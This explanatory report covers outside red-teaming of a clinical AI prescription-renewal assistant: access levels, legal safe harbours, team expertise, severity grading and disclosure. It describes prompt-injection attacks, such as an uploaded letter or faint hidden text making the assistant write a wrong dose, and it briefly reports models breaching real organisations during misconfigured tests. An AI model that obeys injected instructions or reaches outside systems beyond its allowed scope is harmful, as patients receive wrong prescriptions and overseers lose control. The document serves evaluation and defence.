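The flaws that outsiders publish after a product's release do not show what share of its flaws internal testing caught. Suppose one developer's staff found and repaired 95 of 100 flaws before launch, while another's found none of the five in its product. Both products would launch with five flaws, and if outsiders found and published all of them, the two companies would have identical public records.

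Outside testers also filter the evidence, because a security firm that finds no flaws in a scribe has little to publish. If firms attack 20 products and break three, readers will probably hear only about those three. HiddenLayer says it found the scribe's flaws during routine monitoring of AI products, but it doesn't say how many products it checked without finding any.

The public record probably understates the number of flaws in released products, even if it also understates the share of flaws that developers catch. Outsiders without a company's cooperation see only what a user sees, so they can miss flaws that staff with access to the logs would find. Outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement may find serious flaws and never publish them, and criminals don't publish what they find.

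A developer may also have known about a published flaw and accepted it. Heidi, like Doctronic, responded to Mindgard that language models in general behave this way. Since nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, every company that releases a product built on a language model accepts some of this risk. A hospital should want to know which risks the company accepted and why. If the renewal assistant's developer knew that a patient could make it answer in rhyme, it would be reasonable to leave the problem alone, because the drug list would still work. But if the developer knew that an old letter could change a dose and launched anyway, internal testing would have found the flaw without making the patient any safer.

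Some flaws may not have existed when the developer ran its tests. A model supplier can change the model months after release, and a new connection to a records system can open a new route for attacks. An outsider who finds such a flaw has shown that the developer should have tested again after the change, not that the original tests were poor.

A safeguard outside the model may make an attack irrelevant. *Why Trust Your Agent?* describes 20 attacks prepared for each of three routes into a healthcare agent. In one route, a logged-in user altered data that their own device sent to the system. The redesigned system no longer put that data into the model's instructions, so the researchers used those 20 attacks only on the original version. An outsider who tested the model by itself might still report that it obeys altered data, a danger that the redesigned product doesn't have.

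The redesign couldn't close the other two routes the same way because they ran through visit notes and retrieved records, which the agent has to read to do its job. The renewal assistant has the same problem with patients' messages and uploaded letters. The developer still has to attack the product to find out whether a false dose in those inputs can reach the pharmacy.

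## What access do outside testers need?

An outside tester with an ordinary patient account can find out whether the renewal assistant will state a wrong dose. The tester needs the developer's help to find out whether that dose would reach a pharmacy and which safeguard should have stopped it. Most research on access concerns general-purpose models, and only some of it applies to clinical products.

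### From a public account to the source code

Anyone who can use the assistant can test it through a public account, which shows what a patient could see and do. The main limitation is the number of conversations. If the service allows each account 20 a day, the 3,000 failure-free conversations needed to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.1% would take 150 days. With access to an application programming interface (API), the tester's software can send messages to the assistant directly, and it might finish in a day if the developer lifted the usual rate limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few results for statistical significance.

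Seeing the system prompt and the tool descriptions saves testers from having to work out how the system is set up. A tool description lists an action the model can take, such as sending a prescription, and the details the model must supply. If those details include the dose, the tester knows that a wrong dose might get through. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels and include the system prompt in the lowest, so a clinical developer that keeps it secret offers less than even that level.

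A staging copy of the system lets the tester trace a false dose from the chat to the physician's note and the prescription. Logs and escalation records from real use can show how often the assistant passed patients to a physician and how long the physician spent on each note.

Switching off safeguards one at a time shows how much each contributes. Suppose the developer has added a dose check to the assistant. The model gives a wrong dose in 20% of a tester's attempts, the dose check misses 5% of those, and the physician misses 30% of the ones that remain. An attempt then succeeds 0.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3), so the tester has a 41% chance of seeing no failure in 300 attempts, even though the physician misses 30% of the wrong doses that reach her. With the dose check off, the tester could show the physician 100 wrong doses and estimate her error rate to within about ten percentage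 points. That estimate might still be too low, since the doses that a dose check misses may also be the hardest for a person to notice.

The highest level of access includes the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the developer's internal test results. A tester can read the drug list's code and find out in minutes whether it checks doses. The internal results show which attacks the staff have already tried, so the tester can concentrate on others.

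| Access | Question it lets a tester answer | Developer's cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Can a patient get an unsafe reply? | Little beyond what every user already poses |
| API without ordinary rate limits | How often does the failure occur? | Computing fees, and misuse if someone steals the access key |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | What can the model do, and what should have stopped it? | Competitors or attackers may learn from a leak |
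| Staging copy | Does the unsafe reply become a false note or a wrong prescription? | Staff time to build the copy and keep it up to date |
| Logs and escalation records | Has this happened to real patients, and did anyone notice? | Exposure of patients' information |
| Safeguards switched off one at a time | Which safeguard stops the harm, and how often? | Engineering work, and an unprotected copy that someone could misuse |
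| Source code, weights and internal test results | Could a harmful route exist that no test has triggered? | Theft of trade secrets, and embarrassing internal findings |

A clinical developer can't always grant everything in the last row. If it rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, it has no weights to share, and the tester would have to ask the supplier for them. That may not matter much for a product like the renewal assistant, because the code that sends prescriptions is usually the developer's own and has more effect on whether a wrong dose reaches a patient.

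Testers also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of those models. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

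### One unsafe dose, seen from three places

A tester plays a woman who takes 10 mg of a blood-pressure drug. The tester uploads an old hospital letter that mentions 40 mg, and the assistant says it will renew her tablets at 40 mg. The same thing happens in 30 of 50 new conversations. When the tester leaves out the letter, the assistant states 10 mg every time.

From the chat alone, she can conclude that the letter causes the error and that the error is common. She can't tell whether the prescription would also say 40 mg, and she shouldn't complete the renewal to find out, because a real pharmacy might fill it. If the developer replies that a later check would have caught the dose, she can't show otherwise.

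She repeats the 50 conversations on a staging copy and lets the renewals go through. The physician's note lists 40 mg in all 30 of the bad conversations. Of the 30 prescriptions that follow, the simulated pharmacy receives 18 for 40 mg and 12 for the correct 10 mg. She can now report a corrupted record in 60% of conversations and an unsafe action in 36%. She still doesn't know why 12 prescriptions were correct, so she can't say whether a safeguard is working or they were correct by chance.

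The logs of those conversations show that the model looked up the woman's pharmacy record before filling in the prescription in the 12 harmless cases, but not in the other 18. The code doesn't require the model to look up the record, and it doesn't compare the two doses. The repair is now fairly obvious, since ordinary software could fetch the dose so that the model never has to supply it. The developer can also search its logs from real use for patients whose dose changed after they uploaded a letter, and telephone any it finds.

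### Is outside access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case against relying on black-box access, which lets testers only send inputs and examine outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's inner workings, including its weights. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to everything around the model, such as code, documentation, data and internal test results.

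They argue first that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Black-box testers also can't study one component at a time. When the renewal assistant refuses a request, a filter may have caught the patient's message, the model may have declined, or another filter may have replaced the model's answer. Someone who removes or changes one of these components needs to know which one caused the refusal.

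White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. A tester can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and choose those that bring a failure closer, whereas a black-box tester must rely on trial and error. Testers can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires more access.

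One objection to giving testers a model's weights is that a patient who wants extra tablets will never see them, so a failure that only someone with the weights can produce is weak evidence of what that patient could make the model do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing faithfully reflects how a system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google went further in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

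The reply is right about how to rate a failure once someone has found it. A hospital should worry more about a wrong dose that any patient can cause than about one that requires access to the weights. The reply is less persuasive about how to search for failures. There may be thousands of attackers with as much time as they like, while a hired team may have two weeks, and inside access partly makes up for that difference. Attackers can also use inside access to a different model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models were developed on an open model, with full access to its weights, and then worked on the closed one too.

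The woman with the old letter isn't an attacker, and it would be strange to leave the missing dose check undiscovered because she couldn't read the code. Testers can show that a product is unsafe with outside access alone, but a developer who wants to claim it is safe needs to let them see more.

### Trade secrets and secure rooms

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A leaked system prompt could help a competitor copy the product, and a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which a small clinical company may not have.

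Other fields have faced most of these problems. Testers can work on the developer's premises, in a secure room where they inspect code and weights but take nothing away. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival AI companies regularly try to recruit those employees.

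Testers could also work remotely, through an interface that runs analyses on the model without releasing its weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a tester opens, and a single member of staff who handles the testers' requests. Some of this would be excessive for a prescription service. A developer that already has a staging copy could give two testers accounts on it for a month and ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

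The wording of that agreement affects the testers' independence. A clause that stops them from publishing source code protects a trade secret, but one that covers everything they learn also lets the developer suppress the finding about the old letter. A reasonable agreement would list the protected material and let the testers publish the failures, their frequency and their severity after an agreed time.

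Openness may also benefit the developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, because testers can rerun surprising results and understand their context. If the assistant had a dose check, a tester with a staging copy would see it work and wouldn't publish an alarming report about 40 mg.

### Freezing the version

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. That version includes every part of the clinical AI system, down to the model's settings and the instructions to the physicians who review its work. If nobody records all of this, the developer can answer any unwelcome finding by saying that the testers attacked something else, as Doctronic did.

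The developer could take a dated snapshot of every part and calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The testers would put the fingerprints in their report. They could also run the same 50 harmless conversations on the staging copy and on the public service, and ask for an explanation if the answers differ noticeably. This would expose a staging copy that the developer had forgotten to update or had made safer for the test, though it would not prove that the two are identical.

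Freezing the model is harder when it belongs to another company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems evaluators have had with model providers, including updates mid-evaluation that invalidated earlier results. Some providers, when overloaded, switched to a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone. If the assistant's model changes halfway through 300 attacks that cause no failures, the testers have only 150 results for the current version, and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to about 2%. Some suppliers offer dated versions of their models that they promise not to change, and a clinical developer could use the same one for the test and the live service.

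The frozen copy is also useful after the test, because if the developer deletes it, nobody can rerun the test on it to check a disputed result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies, says in its report on third-party assessments that repeating an evaluation may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

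Testers should then repeat at least part of the work when the product changes, and how much depends on the change. If the developer adds one drug to the list, unit tests and a few conversations about that drug might be enough. If the developer changes the model, testers should search for new failures. Retesting only the known failures is unreliable when the number of retests is small. A flaw that occurs in 5% of conversations has an 8% chance of not appearing in 50 retests, and it takes 90 retests to bring that chance below 1%.

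### Permission to test

Outside testers may have access to a product but not permission to test it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies prohibited much red-teaming work, such as jailbreaking. Companies could respond to violations by closing the tester's account or going to court. They knew of good-faith researchers who had had accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Their account of how this discourages research is based on informal discussions with colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the rules deterred completely, so the effect may be larger than they observed.

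American law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted material. It isn't clear how these laws apply to someone who only sends messages to a chatbot. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the first law for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, said Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A tester who gets a chatbot to recommend a triple dose may have found a safety problem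 but no security flaw.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies commit to two safe harbours for researchers. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, test only the agreed systems and avoid other people's data. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer an independent appeal. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide which researchers qualify, so that the company couldn't favour those it is friendly with.

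An attacker might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on how people behave, which a court can examine afterwards, so a patient who uses a jailbreak to get drugs remains liable. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because the company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do. They therefore suggest vetting researchers in advance. In a clinical product, an automatic lock after repeated suspicious requests is itself a safeguard, so testers who are exempt from it should also make some attempts with the lock switched on. Otherwise they will overstate what a patient could achieve.

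### Which developers offer protection now

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Protections have since improved, but unevenly.

Among the large companies, OpenAI makes the clearest promise of safe harbour. The rules of its security bounty, as of November 2025, exclude jailbreaks from payment, but OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on "model issues" that follows the rules. Researchers may use only their own accounts. OpenAI (2026) later added a safety bounty that covers some indirect prompt injections. It pays for an attack in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do harm or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. An attack in which a planted letter changed one dose in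 ten would therefore not qualify.

Anthropic's promise is narrower. Under its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic won't take legal action over good-faith research into vulnerabilities, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised the same arrangement two years earlier. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the legal promise covers jailbreak research.

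Microsoft runs its Copilot bounty under its own legal safe harbour, according to its *Copilot Bounty Program*. Google left jailbreaks out when it launched its AI bounty. It explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. That reasoning is weaker for a clinical product whose notes are kept after the session ends.

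OpenAI and Anthropic invite some people to attempt jailbreaks, mostly on questions about biological threats. Anthropic has offered accepted participants up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biological questions. Participants in OpenAI's equivalent program must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. This commissioned testing doesn't cover whether a model recommends wrong doses.

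The ordinary bounty rules restrict publication as well. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until it authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline, although it says it supports their right to publish. A tester who accepts these terms is no longer fully independent if the company can withhold consent.

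HackerOne has tried to create a common standard with a safe harbour for AI research, launched on 20 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempt good-faith researchers from conflicting terms of service, promise not to sue them, and promise to confirm that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues. The statement covers research into unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so it would cover research that finds a wrong dose.

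No company can authorise tests on systems that belong to others, as the statement makes clear. This is a serious limitation for clinical products, which often combine several companies' services. The renewal assistant's developer could promise not to sue a tester, but the model's supplier could still close her account, and the pharmacy network might object. A company's promise also covers only civil claims. A tester who obtains a prescription under a false name may have committed a crime, even if the developer believes her motives were good.

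### Patients' records

Health-privacy law limits access to the logs more than to anything else. In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to most health-care providers and insurers, and to contractors that handle records for them. A developer covered by these rules would usually need to get the patients' authorisation, sign a contract that binds the tester to protect the information, or remove identifying details before sharing conversations with an outside tester. In the European Union, health data belong to a special category with stricter conditions for use.

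Removing identifying details from a chat is difficult because a patient who never gives her name may still mention her employer, her village and her daughter's wedding. One solution is to keep the logs where they are. The tester writes a search using invented records, the developer's staff run it on the real ones, and the tester receives only the totals. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI models, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version before the company runs them on the real one. The tester has to either trust the staff to run the search properly or watch them do it.

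When a test accidentally exposes another person's record, OpenAI's rules require the researcher to stop, report the problem immediately and delete all copies. One exposed record is enough to prove the flaw, and opening more to strengthen the report would harm more patients.

### Keeping the test away from patients

Even a careful tester can cause harm if the test reaches the real service. A wrong prescription might go to a pharmacy. An instruction planted in a shared record might stay there after the test. Fake emergencies might take up a physician's time while a real patient waits.

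A staging copy prevents this only if it has no working connection to the outside world. Its patients, records and pharmacy should be invented, and its access keys should not work on the live system. Before the first attack, the testers can send a routine prescription renewal through the copy and ask the real pharmacy network to confirm that nothing arrived. Physicians who have agreed to take part can review invented cases in separate sessions, without knowing which cases contain an error.

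In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A prescription assistant has far fewer ways to reach outsiders than an AI agent built to attack computers. But if its staging copy can still message a pharmacy, it may do so, so the developer has to block the connection.

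Invented patient records make the test less realistic. Real records contain contradictions, abbreviations and crossed-out doses, and testers who use tidy synthetic records may miss the failures that these cause. The developer can reduce the problem by having clinicians write records with the kinds of mess they see at work.

A tester without the developer's cooperation can test only the live product. She can use her own account and give false answers in a chat that triggers no real action, but she has to stop before she submits a prescription renewal. If the assistant is about to prescribe 40 mg, she can report what it wrote and ask the developer to find out what would have happened next.

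## What expertise does the testing team need, and how should it grade and report what it finds?

Access to the renewal assistant's staging copy and logs is useful only if the testing team can recognise failures in them. The team needs medical training to spot failures that otherwise look like good service, and a security background to spot those that look like ordinary paperwork. It also has to explain how serious each failure is in terms a hospital can use.

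### Who should be on the team

The team needs physicians who treat the condition in question. Suppose a woman asks the assistant to renew her ACE inhibitor and mentions that she is trying for a baby. ACE inhibitors are common blood-pressure drugs that can harm a developing baby, but the assistant congratulates her and renews the same drug at the same dose. A security tester would record a pass because nobody attacked the system and every safeguard worked as designed, but a physician would notice that the assistant should have escalated the request so that someone could discuss a different drug with her.

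Omissions like this may be the most common kind of serious error. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. To catch an omission, a grader has to know what the answer should have included. In this study, 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, rated the possible actions in each case.

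Security testers ask where each piece of text came from. Suppose a patient uploads a clinic letter containing an instruction in print too faint for a person to see, and the instruction causes the model to put the wrong dose in its note. A physician might question the dose, but the letter would look ordinary to her, so she would probably attribute the error to chance. A security tester would examine what the model received and find the hidden instruction.

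Pharmacists know which drugs share an ingredient and which over-the-counter products interfere with a prescription. Without a pharmacist, the team might not think to test a patient who takes the same drug under two brand names. A pharmacist can also judge whether a pharmacy would query a dose increase from 10 mg to 40 mg. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, clinical pharmacists found drug problems and graded their severity, and a second pharmacist rechecked each grade.

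A specialist in clinical workflow, who could be a nurse, knows what happens to the assistant's note after it leaves the chat. For example, the specialist may know that the physician opens 60 notes at the end of a shift and sees only the first three lines of each unless she clicks, while the other testers may assume that she reads the whole note.

The team also needs fluent speakers of the patients' languages. If the assistant leaves the English word "once" in its Spanish instructions, a patient could read "once a day" as eleven times a day, because *once* is Spanish for 11. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people, and said developers' own testing teams probably don't have a fluent speaker of every language those people use.

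Patients notice problems that staff miss or don't report. *Getting the whole story* compared patients' complaints with staff reports of unsafe care. In the sample that two researchers coded independently, 67 of 127 events appeared only in the complaints, 19 only in the staff reports and 41 in both. The sample started from complaints, so it exaggerates the patients' share. Patients on a testing team can also say which symptoms they would be tempted to hide and how they would understand the assistant's advice.

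One person can fill several of these roles, and a team for a small service might have five members. The members should work together, as the clinicians and computer scientists did at the 80-person ChatGPT event. For example, a security tester who finds a way to change the physician's note needs a clinician to say which changes would be dangerous.

### How often clinicians take part

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested whether medical language models still perform well when their input is misleading or hostile. The search covered January 2023 to September 2025. The reviewers recorded whether clinical experts took part, whether their field matched the subject, and whether the test resembled something a clinician might plausibly ask in routine work. A count from the review's table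 of studies gives these results:

| Experts | Studies | Fully plausible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Field matched the subject | 19 | 8 |
| Field did not fully match, or a medical student | 5 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 11 |

The review's text gives the number of studies with any expert involvement as 19 (58%), but its table shows 24. Experts helped design the tests in 21 of those 24 studies and helped assess the answers in 12, including nine where they did both. The table lists the experts' field as unknown in four of the 19, so not all the matches are certain.

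Studies with matched experts were about twice as likely to use plausible tests (42% compared with 21%), but with so few studies the difference could easily be due to chance. Having matched experts doesn't guarantee realistic tests. Three studies used inputs that fit no real clinical process, such as notes with key words replaced by a blank token, and two of them had matched experts.

The review's definition of plausibility also has a drawback for adversarial testing. For 15 of the 19 studies without plausible tests, the reviewers' reason was deceptive intent, such as instructions hidden in an image. An attacker might do this even though a clinician would not. A patient who lies about a blood test to get his tablets would probably count as implausible too, although family doctors see such patients. The reviewers accept that stress tests are essential and want researchers to combine them with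 plausible ones. For a renewal service, the team should ask whether anyone with access to the system, not just a clinician, would do what the test simulates.

The review left out tools that only summarise, and nearly all its studies tested isolated prompts. It therefore provides little evidence about how well researchers have tested notes like the renewal assistant's.

### A procedure that clinicians can follow

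*The PIEE Cycle*, from the Mayo Clinic, describes a red-teaming procedure for clinicians who may know little about AI. The procedure is named after its four phases. In planning and preparation, the team chooses a clinical problem and lists the system's known defences and weaknesses. Information gathering includes writing the prompts, which may use jailbreaks, false authority or distracting details. The team then runs the prompts (execution) and scores the answers for factual accuracy, bias and ethics (evaluation). It repeats the cycle when the model or the medical guidelines change.

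In the framework's example of the supposed senior surgeon and the patient with poorly controlled diabetes, the model told him that it would ideally recommend better blood sugar control before her nose surgery, but that the decision was his. An automatic check for false claims would pass this answer, since every statement in it is defensible. The clinicians marked it down because the model should have opposed an unsafe elective operation.

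The framework's scoring scale needs work. It runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous, yet the designers describe this unsafe answer as receiving "low ratings". Two hospitals could easily read the scale in opposite directions. The procedure also takes a lot of clinicians' time, and its designers optimised it for English. When they published it in June 2025, they had not yet validated it, though a study in three clinical areas at Mayo was under way.

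### Four grades for each finding

The team should give each finding separate grades for how severe the harm is, how easy it is to cause, how many people are exposed to it, and how likely a later check is to stop it.

Hospitals already have scales for severity. NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) sets out five levels:

- no harm;
- low harm, which requires extra observation or minor treatment;
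- moderate harm, which is short-term but requires further treatment or a procedure;
- severe harm, which is permanent or long-term;
- death.

This scale describes what happened to a patient, whereas a good test harms nobody. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals graded each error as if it had reached the patient, without knowing what had happened to the child. They used the NCC MERP index for medication errors, which runs from A to I. Its lowest categories depend on whether an error occurred and reached the patient, so the researchers excluded A and B. AI testers can also assume that each error reaches the patient, and grade the later checks separately. They should agree in advance whether to grade the most likely outcome or the worst reasonable one, since a high dose of a blood-pressure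 drug usually causes dizziness but occasionally a broken hip.

Ease covers the skill, access and number of attempts someone needs to cause the failure. A failure that an honest mistake can cause counts as very easy, because nobody has to try. Exposure is the number of patients who could encounter the failure in a given period, such as a month.

For the later checks, the team can use the categories in the Common Formats, a standard for reporting safety events published by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research. The categories are events that reached the patient, near misses that did not, and unsafe conditions that make an event more likely. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches is a near miss. A drug list that ignores doses is an unsafe condition even when nothing goes wrong.

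Combining the four grades into one score would hide what needs repair. For example, if the developer adds a dose check, the error is more likely to be stopped, but the model is still as easy to mislead. NHS England tells hospitals to keep risk-matrix grades in a separate field from actual harm, and testers can do the same.

Reporting results separately for each severity level also reveals differences that a single average would hide. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models the plans of an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. Clinicians had already graded the harmful steps in those plans on the World Health Organization's severity scale. On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death. Most models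 repeated a smaller share of the more dangerous steps, but GPT-4o still repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones.

### Whether the graders agree

Two graders can agree most of the time and still be unreliable. Suppose they grade the same 100 findings and each calls five severe. They agree that one finding is severe and that 91 are not, and they disagree about the other eight. Their raw agreement is 92%, but they agree on only one of the nine findings that either of them called severe.

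Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example pₑ is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16.

The same problem occurs with real reviewers. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed with each other 92.9% of the time on whether a patient had suffered avoidable harm, but their kappa was only 0.12. They agreed with the study team in only 69.0% of cases, but the kappa was higher, at 0.37. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement in the first comparison and about 51% in the second.

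Training probably helps graders agree. Korean nurses who graded harm on an AHRQ scale reached a kappa of only 0.21 in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, which attributes this partly to a lack of training. The two researchers who graded harm in patients' complaints in *Getting the whole story* reached 0.63, but they used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among their experts, but they counted ratings within two points of each other as agreeing and didn't correct for chance.

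A sensible procedure is for at least two clinicians to practise grading a few findings together, then grade the rest independently. They shouldn't grade their own findings or know which tester made the others. A third clinician settles disagreements. The report should include the original grades, because a finding that one clinician calls harmless and another calls fatal deserves attention whatever the third decides.

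Language models could grade thousands of findings cheaply, but their severity grades are hard to trust. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which models used as judges barely agreed with each other on absolute scores, at about 0.04 on a measure where 0 is chance. Each model was consistent with itself, so running the same judge twice would give false reassurance. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of different models to address this, but the panel's average score has no clear meaning if each model applies a different standard for "severe".

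### Two findings side by side

Suppose the testers get the renewal assistant to write an insulting limerick in 45 of 50 attempts. The text appears only in the chat and reaches no record. The other finding is the old hospital letter that put 40 mg in the physician's note in 30 of 50 conversations. To measure the later check, the testers show the 30 wrong notes to physicians among other invented cases, and the physicians notice ten. The grades might look like this:

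| | Insulting limerick | Wrong dose in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Severity if it reaches the patient | No harm | Moderate, or severe after a bad fall |
| Ease | Works in 90% of attempts, but the user has to ask for it | Happens in 60% of conversations, with no skill or bad intent |
| People exposed | The user who asked | About 200 patients a month who upload an old letter |
| Chance that a later check stops it | Not needed, since the text ends with the chat | About a third, and only after the prescription has gone out |

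In the staging copy, 18 of the 50 conversations with the old letter ended in a prescription for 40 mg. At that rate, 200 patients a month would mean about 72 wrong prescriptions, and 48 would remain uncorrected if physicians noticed a third of them. A ranking by attack success rate would still put the limerick first, and the developer might also repair it first because a screenshot of it would be more embarrassing.

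The physicians noticed ten of the 30 notes, so their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Even at 53%, about 34 wrong prescriptions a month would remain, so the repair can't wait for a better estimate. The limerick's grade depends on the circumstances. If the assistant, without being asked, insulted a patient who had just said she was depressed, that would be a separate and more serious finding.

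### What the report must state

Readers can't interpret a finding unless they know how the testers got it. A usable report states:

- the version of every part of the system, including the supplier's model, and the dates of the test;
- the access the testers had, and which safeguards were switched on;
- the scope, meaning the harms they looked for and the people they imitated;
- the number of attempts, including those that failed, and whether the testers adapted after each one;
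- the success rate at each stage, such as 30 of 50 notes and 18 of 50 prescriptions;
- full transcripts, though the public copy can leave out wording that would help someone repeat an attack;
- the clinical judgement, with the graders' fields, their four grades for each finding and how far they agreed;
- what nobody tested, such as other languages or a physician working at normal speed;
- who paid, who saw the draft and who could have stopped publication.

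The team should report what it didn't test. Otherwise, a developer could advertise its assistant as independently tested when the team had tried it only in English. Testers may be tempted to leave out these gaps because they make the work look incomplete.

### From the first message to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports a flaw to the developer first, then waits an agreed or announced time before publishing it. Software companies have worked this way for decades. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improves security and makes companies release fixes much faster.

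Reporting starts with a contact address read by someone who can recognise a clinical danger and knows whom to alert urgently. An ordinary support queue may not be enough, as Mindgard found when its tickets to Doctronic were closed. The developer should then acknowledge the report within a day or two, give the tester a named contact and have a clinician make an initial assessment of the harm.

The tester and the developer then agree on a deadline. Ninety days is common in software security, but at 72 wrong prescriptions a month, the old letter would cause more than 200 in that time. The tester should therefore ask for an immediate stopgap. The developer could switch off uploads the same afternoon and take several weeks to make the permanent repair. Ninety days is longer than the limerick problem needs, but the delay would do no harm.

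After the repair, the testers rerun the 50 conversations. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6%, so they should run more. They should also look for other routes to the same wrong dose, such as a photo of an old pill bottle, and check that the assistant still accepts a real change of dose from the patient's doctor. Longpre and colleagues note that users often can't see which version they have, so the testers need the frozen copy as well as the repaired one.

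Hospitals that use the product should hear about a dangerous flaw before the public does, and often before the repair is ready. They can turn off the feature and search their records for patients whose dose changed after an upload, and any who received a wrong dose should get a telephone call. The developer should also notify the regulator that oversees the service and, if the fault lies in the model, the model's supplier.

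The testers then publish the report, with any reply from the developer. If the developer has done nothing by the deadline, the testers publish anyway but can withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer adds the case to its own test suite so that a later update can't bring the flaw back unnoticed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends using findings in later testing.

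### Standard forms for AI flaws

People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know where to report it. According to Longpre, they tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media before somebody else does.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems for FLARE-AI. The forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two ask about the reporter's plans to publish, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

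In response, they built a reporting form called FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Early on, reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and their answers determine which questions follow. They can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a similar system for recipients, who would subscribe to tags, such as a model's name, and receive every report with those tags.

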